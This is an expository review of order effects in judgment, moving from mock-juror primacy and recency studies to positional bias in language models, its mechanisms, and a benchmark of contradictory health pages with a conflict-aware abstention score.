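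Alternating the evidence did not remove the difference. Two more groups read incriminating and exonerating pieces in turn. The group that read an exonerating piece last ended at 43, while the group that read an incriminating piece last ended at 55. Maegherman and colleagues combined these groups in their main comparisons and did not test the gap between them, and the groups already differed by about 3 points before seeing any evidence. However, the gap is at least as large as the one between the students who read the evidence in blocks. An order that looks balanced may therefore still favour the side whose evidence comes last.

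The order had no significant effect on whether the students would convict, possibly because a juror votes to convict only when the probability of guilt passes some threshold. A shift from 42 to 53 percent would not change the vote of a juror who requires 90 percent. An order effect can therefore appear in probability ratings but not in verdicts, although order did affect verdicts in the experiments by Qiao and Lagnado and by Engel and colleagues.

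Some reported effects are smaller. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which McKenzie and colleagues (2002) gave mock jurors a strong prosecution case and a weak defence. Confidence in guilt was 0.72 when the defence came last and 0.75 when the prosecution came last.

Legal training does not seem to prevent recency effects. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without a legal background, all in Poland. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. On a scale from 0 to 1, final ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating part came last, by 0.21 for laypeople, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between these groups were not significant, but the professional groups were small, so professionals may still be somewhat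 less affected. Participants read the cases at home in printed booklets, so the researchers could not check that they read the parts in the intended order. The order effect appeared again in a supervised repeat with psychology students.

In half of their cases, Wojciechowski and colleagues also had participants rate the first part before reading the second. Recency was stronger in those cases, whereas Engel and colleagues found no such increase when they asked participants which way they were leaning. The questions differed, however. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked for a rating on a ten-point scale, while Engel and colleagues asked for a choice between guilty and not guilty that they explicitly described as non-binding. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that more frequent judgments made people less likely to move away from their initial belief about a suspect. An intermediate judgment can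 evidently affect later ones, but the effect differed across these experiments.

### Where primacy appears

Pennington (1982) argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* that earlier experiments had found recency effects because they did not imitate a courtroom well enough. He kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest incriminating witnesses came first and gave their strongest testimony first. This primacy effect concerns how to arrange witnesses within a trial more than which side benefits from going last, but it conflicts with the 2021 experiments, in which strong evidence had the most influence at the end.

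Stone (1969) is harder to reconcile with the 1992 model. According to Engel and colleagues, mock jurors in that experiment read one side's case and marked a tentative verdict, then read the other side's case and marked another. The model predicts recency when people make a judgment after each of two opposing cases, but Stone found clear primacy.

Opening statements also seem to help the side that makes them early. Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985) found that the defence was more likely to win an acquittal if it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. However, Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) found that a detailed defence opening reduced guilty verdicts only when the prosecution's opening was brief. Unlike evidence, an opening statement tells jurors how to interpret what they are about to hear, so it can have a primacy effect even if the evidence itself has a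 recency effect.

Order effects may also depend on whether each side discusses the opposing evidence. In an experiment by Insko (1962), which Engel and colleagues also review, each side's statement was either one-sided, presenting only its own case, or two-sided, discussing the opposing evidence as well. Recency appeared when a one-sided statement came first and a two-sided one came second. If jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, a two-sided statement followed by a one-sided one produced primacy.

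Pretrial publicity produced both recency and primacy effects in the same people. In *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors’ Decisions and Predecisional Distortion*, Ruva, Mayes and colleagues (2012) had mock jurors read eight news stories over 10 to 12 days before watching a murder trial. Some read both positive and negative stories about the case, either alternating or in blocks. While reading, these jurors tended to favour the side that the latest stories supported. But primacy appeared in their verdicts and in a measure of how far they distorted new information to fit their current opinion. A test that stopped before the trial would have missed the primacy in their verdicts.

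Charman and colleagues (2016) found a similar split in a much shorter task that used DNA evidence and an alibi. According to Maegherman and colleagues' summary, the first piece of evidence influenced how participants evaluated the next one, but the last piece had more influence on their overall assessment of guilt, which is a recency effect.

Averaging across people may also hide order effects, because the effects can run in opposite directions for different people and cancel out. The same review by Engel and colleagues describes an experiment by Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) in which people saw an ambiguous piece of evidence with one side's explanation either before or after it. The explanation influenced people who enjoy effortful thinking more when it came before the evidence, and people who do not more when it came after.

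### Stories and coherence shifts

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story instead of adjusting a running probability after each piece of evidence. According to their story model, a juror uses the evidence and general knowledge to work out what happened and why, then matches that story to the available verdicts. The Jury Expert's *Jury Decision Making in Excuse Defense Cases* (2015) lists four standards by which jurors judge a story. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence is whether it is consistent, plausible and complete, and uniqueness is whether it lacks a good rival. Goodness of fit is how well it matches the legal definition of the offence.

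If jurors wait for all the evidence and then build the best story, which side presents first should matter little, but an order that makes one side's story easier to follow should matter a great deal. Pennington and Hastie tested this in 1988 by arranging one side's evidence in the order of events and the other's in the order witnesses had testified. The total evidence was the same, but a majority convicted when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and a majority acquitted when only the defence's was. Neither primacy nor recency explains this order effect.

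Qiao and Lagnado suggest that participants built stories when they read whole sets of evidence and adjusted a probability when they read one item at a time. That would explain why order mattered only in the step-by-step group. It might also explain why people who read whole sets departed from their own ratings of the evidence, since someone who has settled on a story may overlook facts that do not fit it. But the researchers did not ask participants to describe their reasoning, so this explanation remains a guess.

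In theories of coherence-based reasoning, the evidence affects the juror's conclusion, and the emerging conclusion also affects how the juror sees the evidence. Items that support the favoured verdict come to seem stronger, and items against it weaker, until they form a consistent picture. Researchers call this change a coherence shift.

Engel and colleagues measured coherence shifts by asking people to rate the same kinds of evidence before reading a theft case and after giving their verdict. The first ratings were about everyday scenes. In one, a witness was 99 percent sure of having seen a certain person bring flowers for a colleague, and participants rated how strongly this identification supported the conclusion that the person had brought them. After their verdict, participants rated the corresponding evidence in the theft case. Their ratings had moved towards the verdict they chose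 by an average of 4 percent of the scale in the first experiment and 5 percent in the second.

A coherence shift could produce an order effect in either direction, so it does not explain why one occurs rather than the other. Jurors could form an interpretation early and distort later evidence to fit it, causing primacy, or they could pay more attention to late evidence and change their whole interpretation to fit it, causing recency. In Engel and colleagues' experiments, the shifts were also about the same size in every order, although the verdicts differed. The shifts therefore show that jurors reinterpret evidence to suit their decision, but not why the last evidence influenced that decision so much.

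Other evidence suggests that jurors revise their view of individual items. Carlson and Russo (2001), as summarised by Newswise, found that mock jurors interpret new evidence in favour of the side they already lean towards, and recommended delaying any overall judgment for as long as possible. Lagnado and Harvey (2008) found that discrediting a later piece of evidence also reduced belief in an earlier one, particularly when both had pointed the same way. A rule that carries forward only a running probability cannot easily produce this result, because it keeps no record of which earlier items belong together. However, the law students in Maegherman and colleagues' experiment gave the evidence about the same importance ratings in every order, even though their estimates of guilt showed recency.

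### From written cases to courtrooms

Most of these experiments used short written cases. Qiao and Lagnado's took 9 minutes, while a real trial can last for weeks. Lawyers in a real trial also repeat the important evidence in their closing arguments, which might weaken the effect of its original order. Participants in the experiments faced no consequences for a wrong verdict.

Most of the mock jurors also decided alone. Researchers do study group decisions, and Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of deliberating juries, real or mock, published between 1955 and 1999. Deliberation might remind jurors of evidence they had forgotten, but it does not necessarily remove the recency effect. Kerr and Jung (2018) studied what happens when jurors can discuss the evidence before the trial ends. In a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Account for Recency in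 Jury*, they report that evidence presented after the early discussion had relatively more impact on the verdict than evidence presented before it.

The case for giving the defendant the last word therefore relies on extrapolation. Engel and colleagues changed the order of the evidence, not of the closing arguments, and they acknowledge that the fuller context of a trial might neutralise the effect. At sentencing, speaking last may be a disadvantage. Englich and colleagues found that the defence's recommended sentence moved towards the one the prosecution had just demanded, so the defence did not fully counterbalance that demand. This cannot happen in an experiment that fixes what each side says.

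## Lost in the middle: finding one fact in a long context

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on order in language models. It tested whether a model can find one fact in a long prompt, wherever the fact appears, which is a simpler task than deciding between two sides, as mock jurors must. Most of the models tested did best when the fact was near the start or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle. Similarly, people recall the first and last items of a list best.

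### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. They put each question at the end of a prompt, after the answer paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 distractors. The distractors were Wikipedia passages that a retriever had ranked as highly relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. The researchers varied the answer paragraph's position among the distractors and counted a response as correct if it included an accepted answer.

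With 20 documents in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8 percent of the time when the answer paragraph came first, 53.8 percent when it came tenth and 63.2 percent when it came last. With no documents, the model had only its stored knowledge and was right 56.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than when the answer came tenth.

| Accuracy (%) with the answer in place | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | No documents |
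|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

Accuracy varied most for GPT-3.5-Turbo of the four models, with a range of 22 points. LongChat-13B's accuracy fell 16 points when the answer moved from first place to fifteenth and recovered very little at the end, so its curve mostly shows primacy. Accuracy varied by less than 5 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and MPT did best when the answer came last.

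To check whether the models had learned to expect the best search results first, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the results were in random order. The U-shaped curve remained, but accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came later, so an expectation of ranked results may explain a small part of the effect. The curve also remained when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, although the task was easier.

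In a second task, the prompt contained up to 300 pairs of random identifiers instead of prose, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent accuracy in the worst case. When the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it, that model scored perfectly. The same change made little difference to the question-answering curves, so not knowing in advance what to look for was not the only difficulty there.

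### Finding a fact and weighing two claims

In the main experiment, only one document contains the answer and the others do not contradict it. A model that gets the question wrong has usually failed to find or use that document, rather than chosen the wrong one of two conflicting claims. A pair of contradictory pages has no middle position, yet Han and colleagues found that reversing the order of such a pair changed accuracy by 11.1 points on average. We therefore cannot use the U-shaped curve to predict how a model will treat sources that disagree.

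A few questions in the 2023 experiment involved a conflict by accident. One asked which NFL team Robert Griffin III played for. The accepted answer was "free agent", but in the Wikipedia text that supplied the distractors, he played for the Baltimore Ravens. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only unambiguous questions and got similar curves, so these conflicts do not explain the result.

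*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) gives more direct evidence that position mainly affects whether models find a fact. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues hid short passages in long irrelevant text and asked models two questions about each. One passage said that Julie was younger than Julian and that Samantha was younger than Julie. The retrieval question was whether Julie was younger than Julian, which the passage states. The reasoning question was whether Samantha was younger than Julian, which the model has to infer.

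Llama-3.1-70B answered 76 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when it also answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 42 percent when it did not. When retrieval succeeded, the passage's position affected reasoning much less, and for some models hardly at all. The link between retrieval and reasoning may not be causal, since an easy item could make both questions easy, but the researchers kept the items in each dataset equally complex. The results suggest that once a model has found an uncontested fact, it can use it about equally well from anywhere in the context. The passages contained no contradictory facts, so the results don't show whether the same holds when two facts conflict.

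### Newer models and longer inputs

The curve is much flatter in recent large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, or between 10 and 14 questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points. Most of the models still did slightly better when the answer was at either end of the context.

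The comparison with 2023 is not quite fair, because Li and colleagues used randomly chosen passages as distractors, which are easier to tell apart from the answer than passages a retriever picks. A curve that is flat in English also may not be flat in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic, although GPT-5.2's stayed below 3 points in every language.

Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Thinking made accuracy more even across positions. Of the 65 questions on which it helped, they attributed 38 percent to conflicting documents that the model had failed to reconcile without thinking. Even randomly chosen passages can evidently contradict the answer often enough to affect accuracy.

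The choice of questions can also affect whether an experiment finds a position effect. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproduction study, drew repeated samples of topics and found that a small set could hide or exaggerate an ordering effect. It also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies partly to limited topic coverage and the use of language models as judges. When a retriever chose the documents, the effects of order and context size depended strongly on the model and the quality of retrieval. Conclusions from idealised set-ups, where one correct document is always present, did not always carry over to retrieval. A difference of two or three points on 500 questions, in either direction, should therefore be interpreted with some caution.

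Prompt length changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. Earlier tests with a few thousand tokens found the U shape, while one with about 100,000 did not. Veseli and colleagues argue that the shape depends on how much of a model's context window, the longest input it accepts, the prompt fills. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the prompt filled up to about half the window, the models did worst if the relevant passage was in the middle. Beyond that, the advantage of the first position shrank or disappeared, while that of the last position held steady. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions if the passage came last, worse if it was in the middle and worst if it came first.

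The 2023 results fit this account poorly. Twenty documents took up about 2,900 tokens, roughly 72 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window but only 18 percent of the window of its 16,000-token version. The two versions had nearly identical curves, both with strong primacy. The share of the window filled may still be a useful guide for the newer open models that Veseli and colleagues tested. If so, an AI agent should become more prone to recency as search results and program output fill its context, though Veseli and colleagues did not test agents.

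A long prompt can also make evidence harder to use. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the benefit of having the right evidence remains when that evidence is inside a long text. For three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, the benefit fell sharply as the text grew and depended on where the evidence appeared. When the models received only a compact set of retrieved evidence, two Qwen models kept nearly all of the benefit at every length, while Gemma3-12B kept about 84 percent.

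### When the first passage crowds out the rest

Some recent systems show strong primacy and no U shape. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a picture, a question about it and ten text passages to help answer it. One passage was the correct source, and only its position changed. The other nine came from a strong retriever's top 50. On two sets of questions, all three models scored 16 to 26 points higher with the correct passage first than with it last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 45.2 percent with the passage first, 32.3 percent with it in the middle and 28.6 percent with it last.

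The picture does not cause the gap. When the researchers removed only the picture, the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions grew to 22.6 points, and it did not shrink in either of their other two comparisons. On questions from the 2023 experiment, the same three models had gaps of only 5 to 7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the passages. The gap was somewhat smaller for a larger model, at 10.5 points for the version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, compared with 16.5 for the one with 7 billion.

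One model, when asked who operates Dresden's main station, named an operator of the Munich underground. The correct passage was last, and the model had taken its answer from the first, which was about Munich. Such errors could be due to the passage's position or to its apparent relevance, since the most relevant-looking passage normally comes first. Liu, Gu and colleagues separated the two explanations by reversing the order of the nine distractors. The model then took its wrong answer from the first passage, now the least relevant of the nine, 73 times, and from the most relevant one, now ninth, only 7 times.

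They also tested how much a second correct passage helps. On 240 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.8 percent with one correct passage in first place. Adding another in last place raised this to 53.8 percent, which could be chance. With two correct passages in fifth and last place, it scored 41.7 percent. The model thus did better with one correct passage at the front than with two further back, even though those two came from the same Wikipedia article and agreed with each other.

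These errors are closer to a conflict between sources than anything in the 2023 experiment, because a distractor supplies a wrong answer. But the passage about Munich makes no claim about Dresden. The model has mistaken the passage's subject, and a reader could notice that mistake without deciding which source to trust.

Cuconasu and colleagues measured how position changes the effect of misleading passages. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that a model answers from it even though it doesn't contain the answer. This probability was above 80 percent for hard distractors and below 20 percent for weak ones. When they moved a hard distractor through a list of weak ones, the distracting effect on Qwen 2.5 7B was 36 to 44 percent with the hard one near either end and 28 to 34 percent with it in the middle. Useful and misleading passages thus both had more influence near the ends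 of the list.

The two effects interact in a single prompt. With the relevant passage first among five and only weak distractors after it, Qwen was right 80.8 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 75.1 percent with a hard distractor in third place and to 72.9 percent with one in last place.

No arrangement of real search results did better than shuffling them, not even two designed around the positions the model favoured. The researchers' explanation is that a retriever that ranks useful passages highly also ranks hard distractors highly, so any rule based on rank moves both together.

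Their data do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that better placement could not have helped Qwen much. In their controlled test, Qwen's accuracy was 82.7 percent with the relevant passage in the best position and 80.3 percent on average over all five positions, so even perfect placement would have gained only about 2.4 points over a random order. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 would have gained about 15 points, so the finding might not apply to a model whose accuracy depends that much on position.

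Liu, Gu and colleagues tested reordering in a setting where accuracy varied sharply with the correct passage's position. On 254 questions for which the retriever had put a correct passage in its top ten, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.6 percent with that passage at its original rank. Moving it to first place raised accuracy to 50.8 percent, an increase too small to be reliable with so few questions. Moving it to last place lowered accuracy to 42.1 percent, a drop unlikely to be chance. A ranked list already puts many of the best passages near the front, so a bad order can lower accuracy more than a better one can raise it.

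### What happens inside the model

Researchers have looked for the causes of position effects in models' architecture and training. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer computes a new representation of every token from a weighted mix of the tokens available to it, and the weights are called attention. In decoder-only models, which include nearly all current chatbots, a causal mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, so a token can't take in information from the tokens after it.

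A small example shows how this can favour the beginning. Suppose a prompt has three items and each gives equal weight to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the first item contains only itself, the second is half first and half second, and the third is one third of each. So far the last item, from which the model will produce its answer, has no preference. In the next layer it again takes an equal share of all three, but the second item now already contains some of the first. The result is 61 percent first item, 28 percent second and 11 percent third. For $n$ items, the share of item $j$ after two layers is

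$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

With 20 items, the first has a share of 18 percent and the last has 0.25 percent. These numbers show only the direction of the mask's effect when nothing else interferes. The exact values do not apply to real models, which do not spread attention equally and which carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer.

The mask also prevents a model from using a question that comes after the documents while it processes them. An encoder-decoder model avoids this because its encoder works in both directions. Liu and colleagues tested one, Flan-UL2, and found that position changed its accuracy by only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs, it too did worse when the relevant document was in the middle. Its encoder has no causal mask, so the mask cannot be the only cause of the U shape.

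Position encodings, which give the model information about where tokens are or how far apart they are, also matter. ALiBi, one such method, reduces attention steadily with distance. The model writes its answer at the end of the prompt, so the earliest documents are furthest away and lose the most attention. This would produce a recency bias, favouring later documents, and combined with a mask that favours the beginning, it could produce a U-shaped curve. MPT-30B-Instruct uses ALiBi and did best when the document containing the answer came last. LongChat-13B did best when that document came first, and it uses rotary encodings, whose effect does not fall steadily with distance. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

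Training on simple tasks can produce the same curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 words. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. Another was to recall only the last few words, up to seven. Models trained on the second task showed recency, as expected. Those trained on the first recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy became U-shaped.

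Primacy is the more surprising half of this result because the whole-list task did not favour early words, so Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to two other kinds of model. A recurrent network, which reads the list one word at a time and carries a summary forward, recalled the beginning best. T5, an encoder-decoder model, recalled words from all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start its recall at any of them. The researchers conclude that primacy needs both a task that requires recalling the whole list and a model that processes the list in one direction.

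In the decoder-only models, primacy also depended on attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. When the researchers disrupted these sinks, primacy disappeared and the models got worse at recalling the whole list, but their recall of the last few words did not change.

If training causes the bias, different training should change it, and two studies found that it does. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examined retrievers, which can also favour information from one part of a text. Retrievers worked best at whichever position their training examples concentrated on. Those trained on evenly spread examples worked almost equally well at every position and had the best overall results. *LongCrafter* (2026) tested language models with the evidence at five places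 among 20 documents. Models trained on its data almost always found the evidence at all five. Models trained on other datasets did worse as the evidence moved later, with accuracy falling to about 71 percent for one Llama model and 40 percent for one Qwen model.

Instruction tuning is a less likely source of the U shape. Its examples often put the instruction first, which might teach a model to concentrate on the beginning, but Liu and colleagues found that MPT-30B already had the U shape before this stage. Its accuracy varied by nearly 10 points across positions before tuning and by only about 4 afterwards.

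### Whether primacy is unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make the much stronger claim that primacy is a mathematical necessity in any model with a causal mask. They start from what they call positional privilege, the total attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens over all layers. If every token spreads its attention equally, the privilege of token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers is

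$$\Phi(j)=L\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

This is the same sum as in the example above, and it is always largest for the first token. When attention is not equal, this advantage does not always fall from each token to the next, although Wu and colleagues claim that it does under any causal attention. For example, if the first two of three tokens attend only to themselves and the third attends only to the second, then in one layer the second token receives a total weight of 2 and the first only 1. The mask gives early tokens more opportunities to receive attention, but training determines whether later tokens attend to them.

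The theorem about primacy defines primacy bias too broadly, as any difference in a model's output when the input is reversed, whichever end benefits. Under this definition, a model that always believed the last document would have a primacy bias. The proof also assumes that the output depends on position, so it comes close to assuming its conclusion. And understanding language requires some dependence on word order, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things.

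Nor does sequential processing by itself lead to order effects, since a Bayesian reader also takes the pages one at a time.

The claim, in its ordinary sense that early evidence must have more influence, conflicts with several experiments. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, which has a causal mask, favoured only the end of the prompt, while the larger Llama-2 models favoured both ends. Veseli and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B did worst at the beginning once its window was full. Small size does not explain the absence of primacy, because the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in *Lost at the End* strongly favoured the first passage.

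State-space models, such as Mamba, process text from left to right and carry a running state instead of looking back with attention. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared two of them with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, using ten documents and 800 questions. The transformer was 5.2 points more accurate with the answer first than in the middle, while the state-space models were 0.1 and 1.8 points less accurate. All three were more accurate with the answer last than in the middle, by 7.5 to 10.5 points, so the state-space models showed recency without primacy.

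Wu and colleagues' proofs cover only attention and leave state-space models as an open question, so these results count against the broader claim about sequential processing, not the theorems. The results also fit poorly with those of Salvatore and colleagues, whose recurrent network also carried a state forward but did show primacy, though the tasks were very different because that network had learned to recite whole lists. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory, and a closer comparison, between a pure state-space model and one with some attention layers, was inconclusive.

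Small changes to the prompt affected primacy as much as the choice of architecture did. In a test on 200 questions, Behera and colleagues put each question both before and after the documents, and a state-space model went from no primacy to 10.3 points. A different prompt template reduced the transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5, which suggests that the architecture doesn't make the bias inevitable.

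Another theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order of the input. Ten documents have over 3.6 million orders, so exact averaging soon becomes impractical. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes far fewer runs, and by the theorem's formula, 100 orders leave an expected error of at most 5 percentage points. Two conflicting pages have only two orders, so exact averaging takes two runs.

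Wu and colleagues tested their theory on 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3-70B, with an anchoring task. An irrelevant number, the anchor, appears in the text before the model estimates some quantity, and the estimate tends to move towards it. The researchers put the anchor in each of eight sentences in turn. The later the anchor appeared, the less it influenced the estimate, and an exponential decay curve fitted the averages better than the alternatives they tried. This is evidence of primacy in those models, but the anchor was a number they should have ignored, and no second source contradicted it.

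They then predicted how large the same effect would be in people. In their first human experiment, 289 participants estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile and saw an anchor either before or after some background information. The anchor influenced them more when it came first. Wu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But the group means and standard deviations they give imply an effect of about 0.79, above that range.

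The prediction also depends little on the theory. The part of the formula that comes from language models is only about 0.05, so a scaling constant from earlier anchoring research has to multiply it by 7 to 11 to reach the predicted range. The finding that people showed primacy here is still useful, since most of the mock-jury experiments found recency.

The second experiment, with 175 participants, suggests why early information can influence people more than later information. Participants made estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. The advantage of an early anchor was larger with six digits, and it was more than twice as large in the third of participants with the lowest working-memory capacity as in the third with the highest. A person whose memory is already full may have little attention left for what comes later. Transformers have no equivalent limit of a few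 items, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so when people and models both show primacy, the causes are probably different.

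## Two health pages that contradict each other

In most of the "lost in the middle" experiments, only one document contained the answer, so the models rarely had to choose between opposing claims. Han and colleagues tested that choice with the *HealthContradict* dataset. Each of its 920 items pairs a question with two web pages, one correct and one incorrect. The items cover only 81 distinct questions, but no page appears twice. The pages come from general web crawls and range from 23 to more than 30,000 words, with an average of 2,347.

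Han and colleagues tested six open models on every item under five conditions. The prompt contained no page, only the correct page, only the incorrect page, or both pages in either order. The single-page conditions show how much each page helps or harms by itself. The two conditions with both pages form a swap test, so only the order can explain a difference between them. A habit of answering NO, which is the right answer for 73.5 percent of the items, would affect both orders equally.

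The table gives averages for the six models. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 5.7 points |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 45.6 points |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 82.5% | 8.4 points |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 71.4% | 16.8 points |

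The models did about as well with the correct page first as with no pages. They did 11 points worse with the incorrect page first, and four of the six scored below the 73.5 percent they could have reached by always answering NO. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy was 77 percent, about 5 points lower than with no pages.

### How many answers moved each way

All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, but the gap varied widely. Phi-4, the largest model at 14 billion parameters, was right 84.7 percent of the time with the correct page first and 65.3 percent with it second. Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.6 percent of the time with the correct page first and 81.5 percent with it second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

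The flip rates and accuracy gaps can be turned into counts of the answers that moved each way. Phi-4 changed its answer on 232 of the 920 items, and its accuracy gap corresponds to 178 items, so 205 answers followed the first page and 27 the second. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Accuracy gap | Flip rate | Followed the first page | Followed the second page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
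| Phi-4 | 19.3 points | 25.2% | 205 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 points | 16.5% | 146 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 points | 16.7% | 140 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 points | 25.1% | 157 | 74 |
| Meditron3-8B | 7.2 points | 16.5% | 109 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.1 points | 11.4% | 62 | 43 |

Qwen3-8B, the model in the cholesterol example, favored the first page most consistently, following it in 146 of its 152 flips. Han and colleagues describe Qwen3.5-9B as much closer to treating the two pages symmetrically. That is true on average, but about one in nine of its answers still depended on the order.

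The significance tests treat the 920 items as independent, but each question has more than 11 items on average. A model that is unsure about one question may flip on many of its items, so the tests overstate the evidence. The other five models' gaps had p-values below one in ten million, so their primacy effects are probably not due to chance, but the benchmark has less variety than its size suggests.

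The swap test also can't show why the first page had more influence. The prompt gave the question first, then the two pages with no titles or numbers, so the first page was also the one nearest the question. Liu and colleagues put the question after the documents in their 2023 experiment. Repeating the health test with the question last would show whether the models favour the first page or the page nearest the question.

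### Why confidence is a poor warning

Han and colleagues defined a model's confidence as the larger of the probabilities it gave to YES and NO. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence, compared average confidence with accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If average confidence in a band is 95 percent but accuracy is only 75 percent, the gap is 20 points.

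Moving the incorrect page to the front doubled the average calibration error, because accuracy fell by 11.1 points while confidence fell by only 1.1. For Phi-4, accuracy fell by 19.3 points and confidence by 2.2. The exception was Meditron3-8B, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose calibration error fell from 4.8 to 2.2 points even though it made more mistakes. This can happen because calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is similarly low.

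Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 75 percent of the time when the correct page came first, but only 65 percent when it came second. With the incorrect page alone, the figure was 48 percent, slightly worse than chance.

Adding the incorrect page to a prompt that contained only the correct one reduced confidence in every model, by an average of 4.8 points when the incorrect page came second and 6.0 when it came first. But accuracy fell much further, by 9 and 20 points respectively.

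Adding the correct page in front of the incorrect one, by contrast, made four of the six models more certain on average. For Qwen3-8B, the typical odds in favour of whichever answer it chose rose about fifty-fold. Han and colleagues argue that this happens because confidence often depends on which page dominates, not on whether the pages disagree. The models' stored knowledge probably contributes too. They were right 82 percent of the time without any pages, so the correct page usually agreed with their stored knowledge, and together the two can outweigh the incorrect page.

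A rise in confidence can be rational. A Bayesian who is 80 percent sure of NO may read strong evidence for YES and end up 90 percent sure of YES. That reader would reach 90 percent whichever page came first, but the models' average certainty was slightly lower when the correct page came after the incorrect one than when it came before.

### A score for deciding when not to answer

A medical system could decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Since confidence alone is a poor guide, Han and colleagues combined it with a second estimate in what they call a conflict-aware abstention score:

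$$s(x)=(1-\alpha)\,c(x)-\alpha\,r(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in its answer to item $x$, and $r(x)$ is the estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with a confidence above 0.7. The main experiments used a weight $\alpha$ of 0.5. The system ranks its answers by $s(x)$, gives those with the highest scores and withholds the rest. An answer with a confidence of 0.98 and an estimated risk of 0.60 scores 0.19. Another with a confidence of 0.85 and a risk of 0.10 scores 0.375, so the system ranks it higher even though the model is less confident in it.

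The risk estimate comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its inputs are the model's uncertainty on the item and numerical representations of the question and pages. Han and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the items and tested it on the rest. The table compares the accuracy of the answers given when the system ranks them by confidence alone and when it ranks them by the new score.

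| Target share answered | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: new score | Incorrect page first: confidence | Incorrect page first: new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
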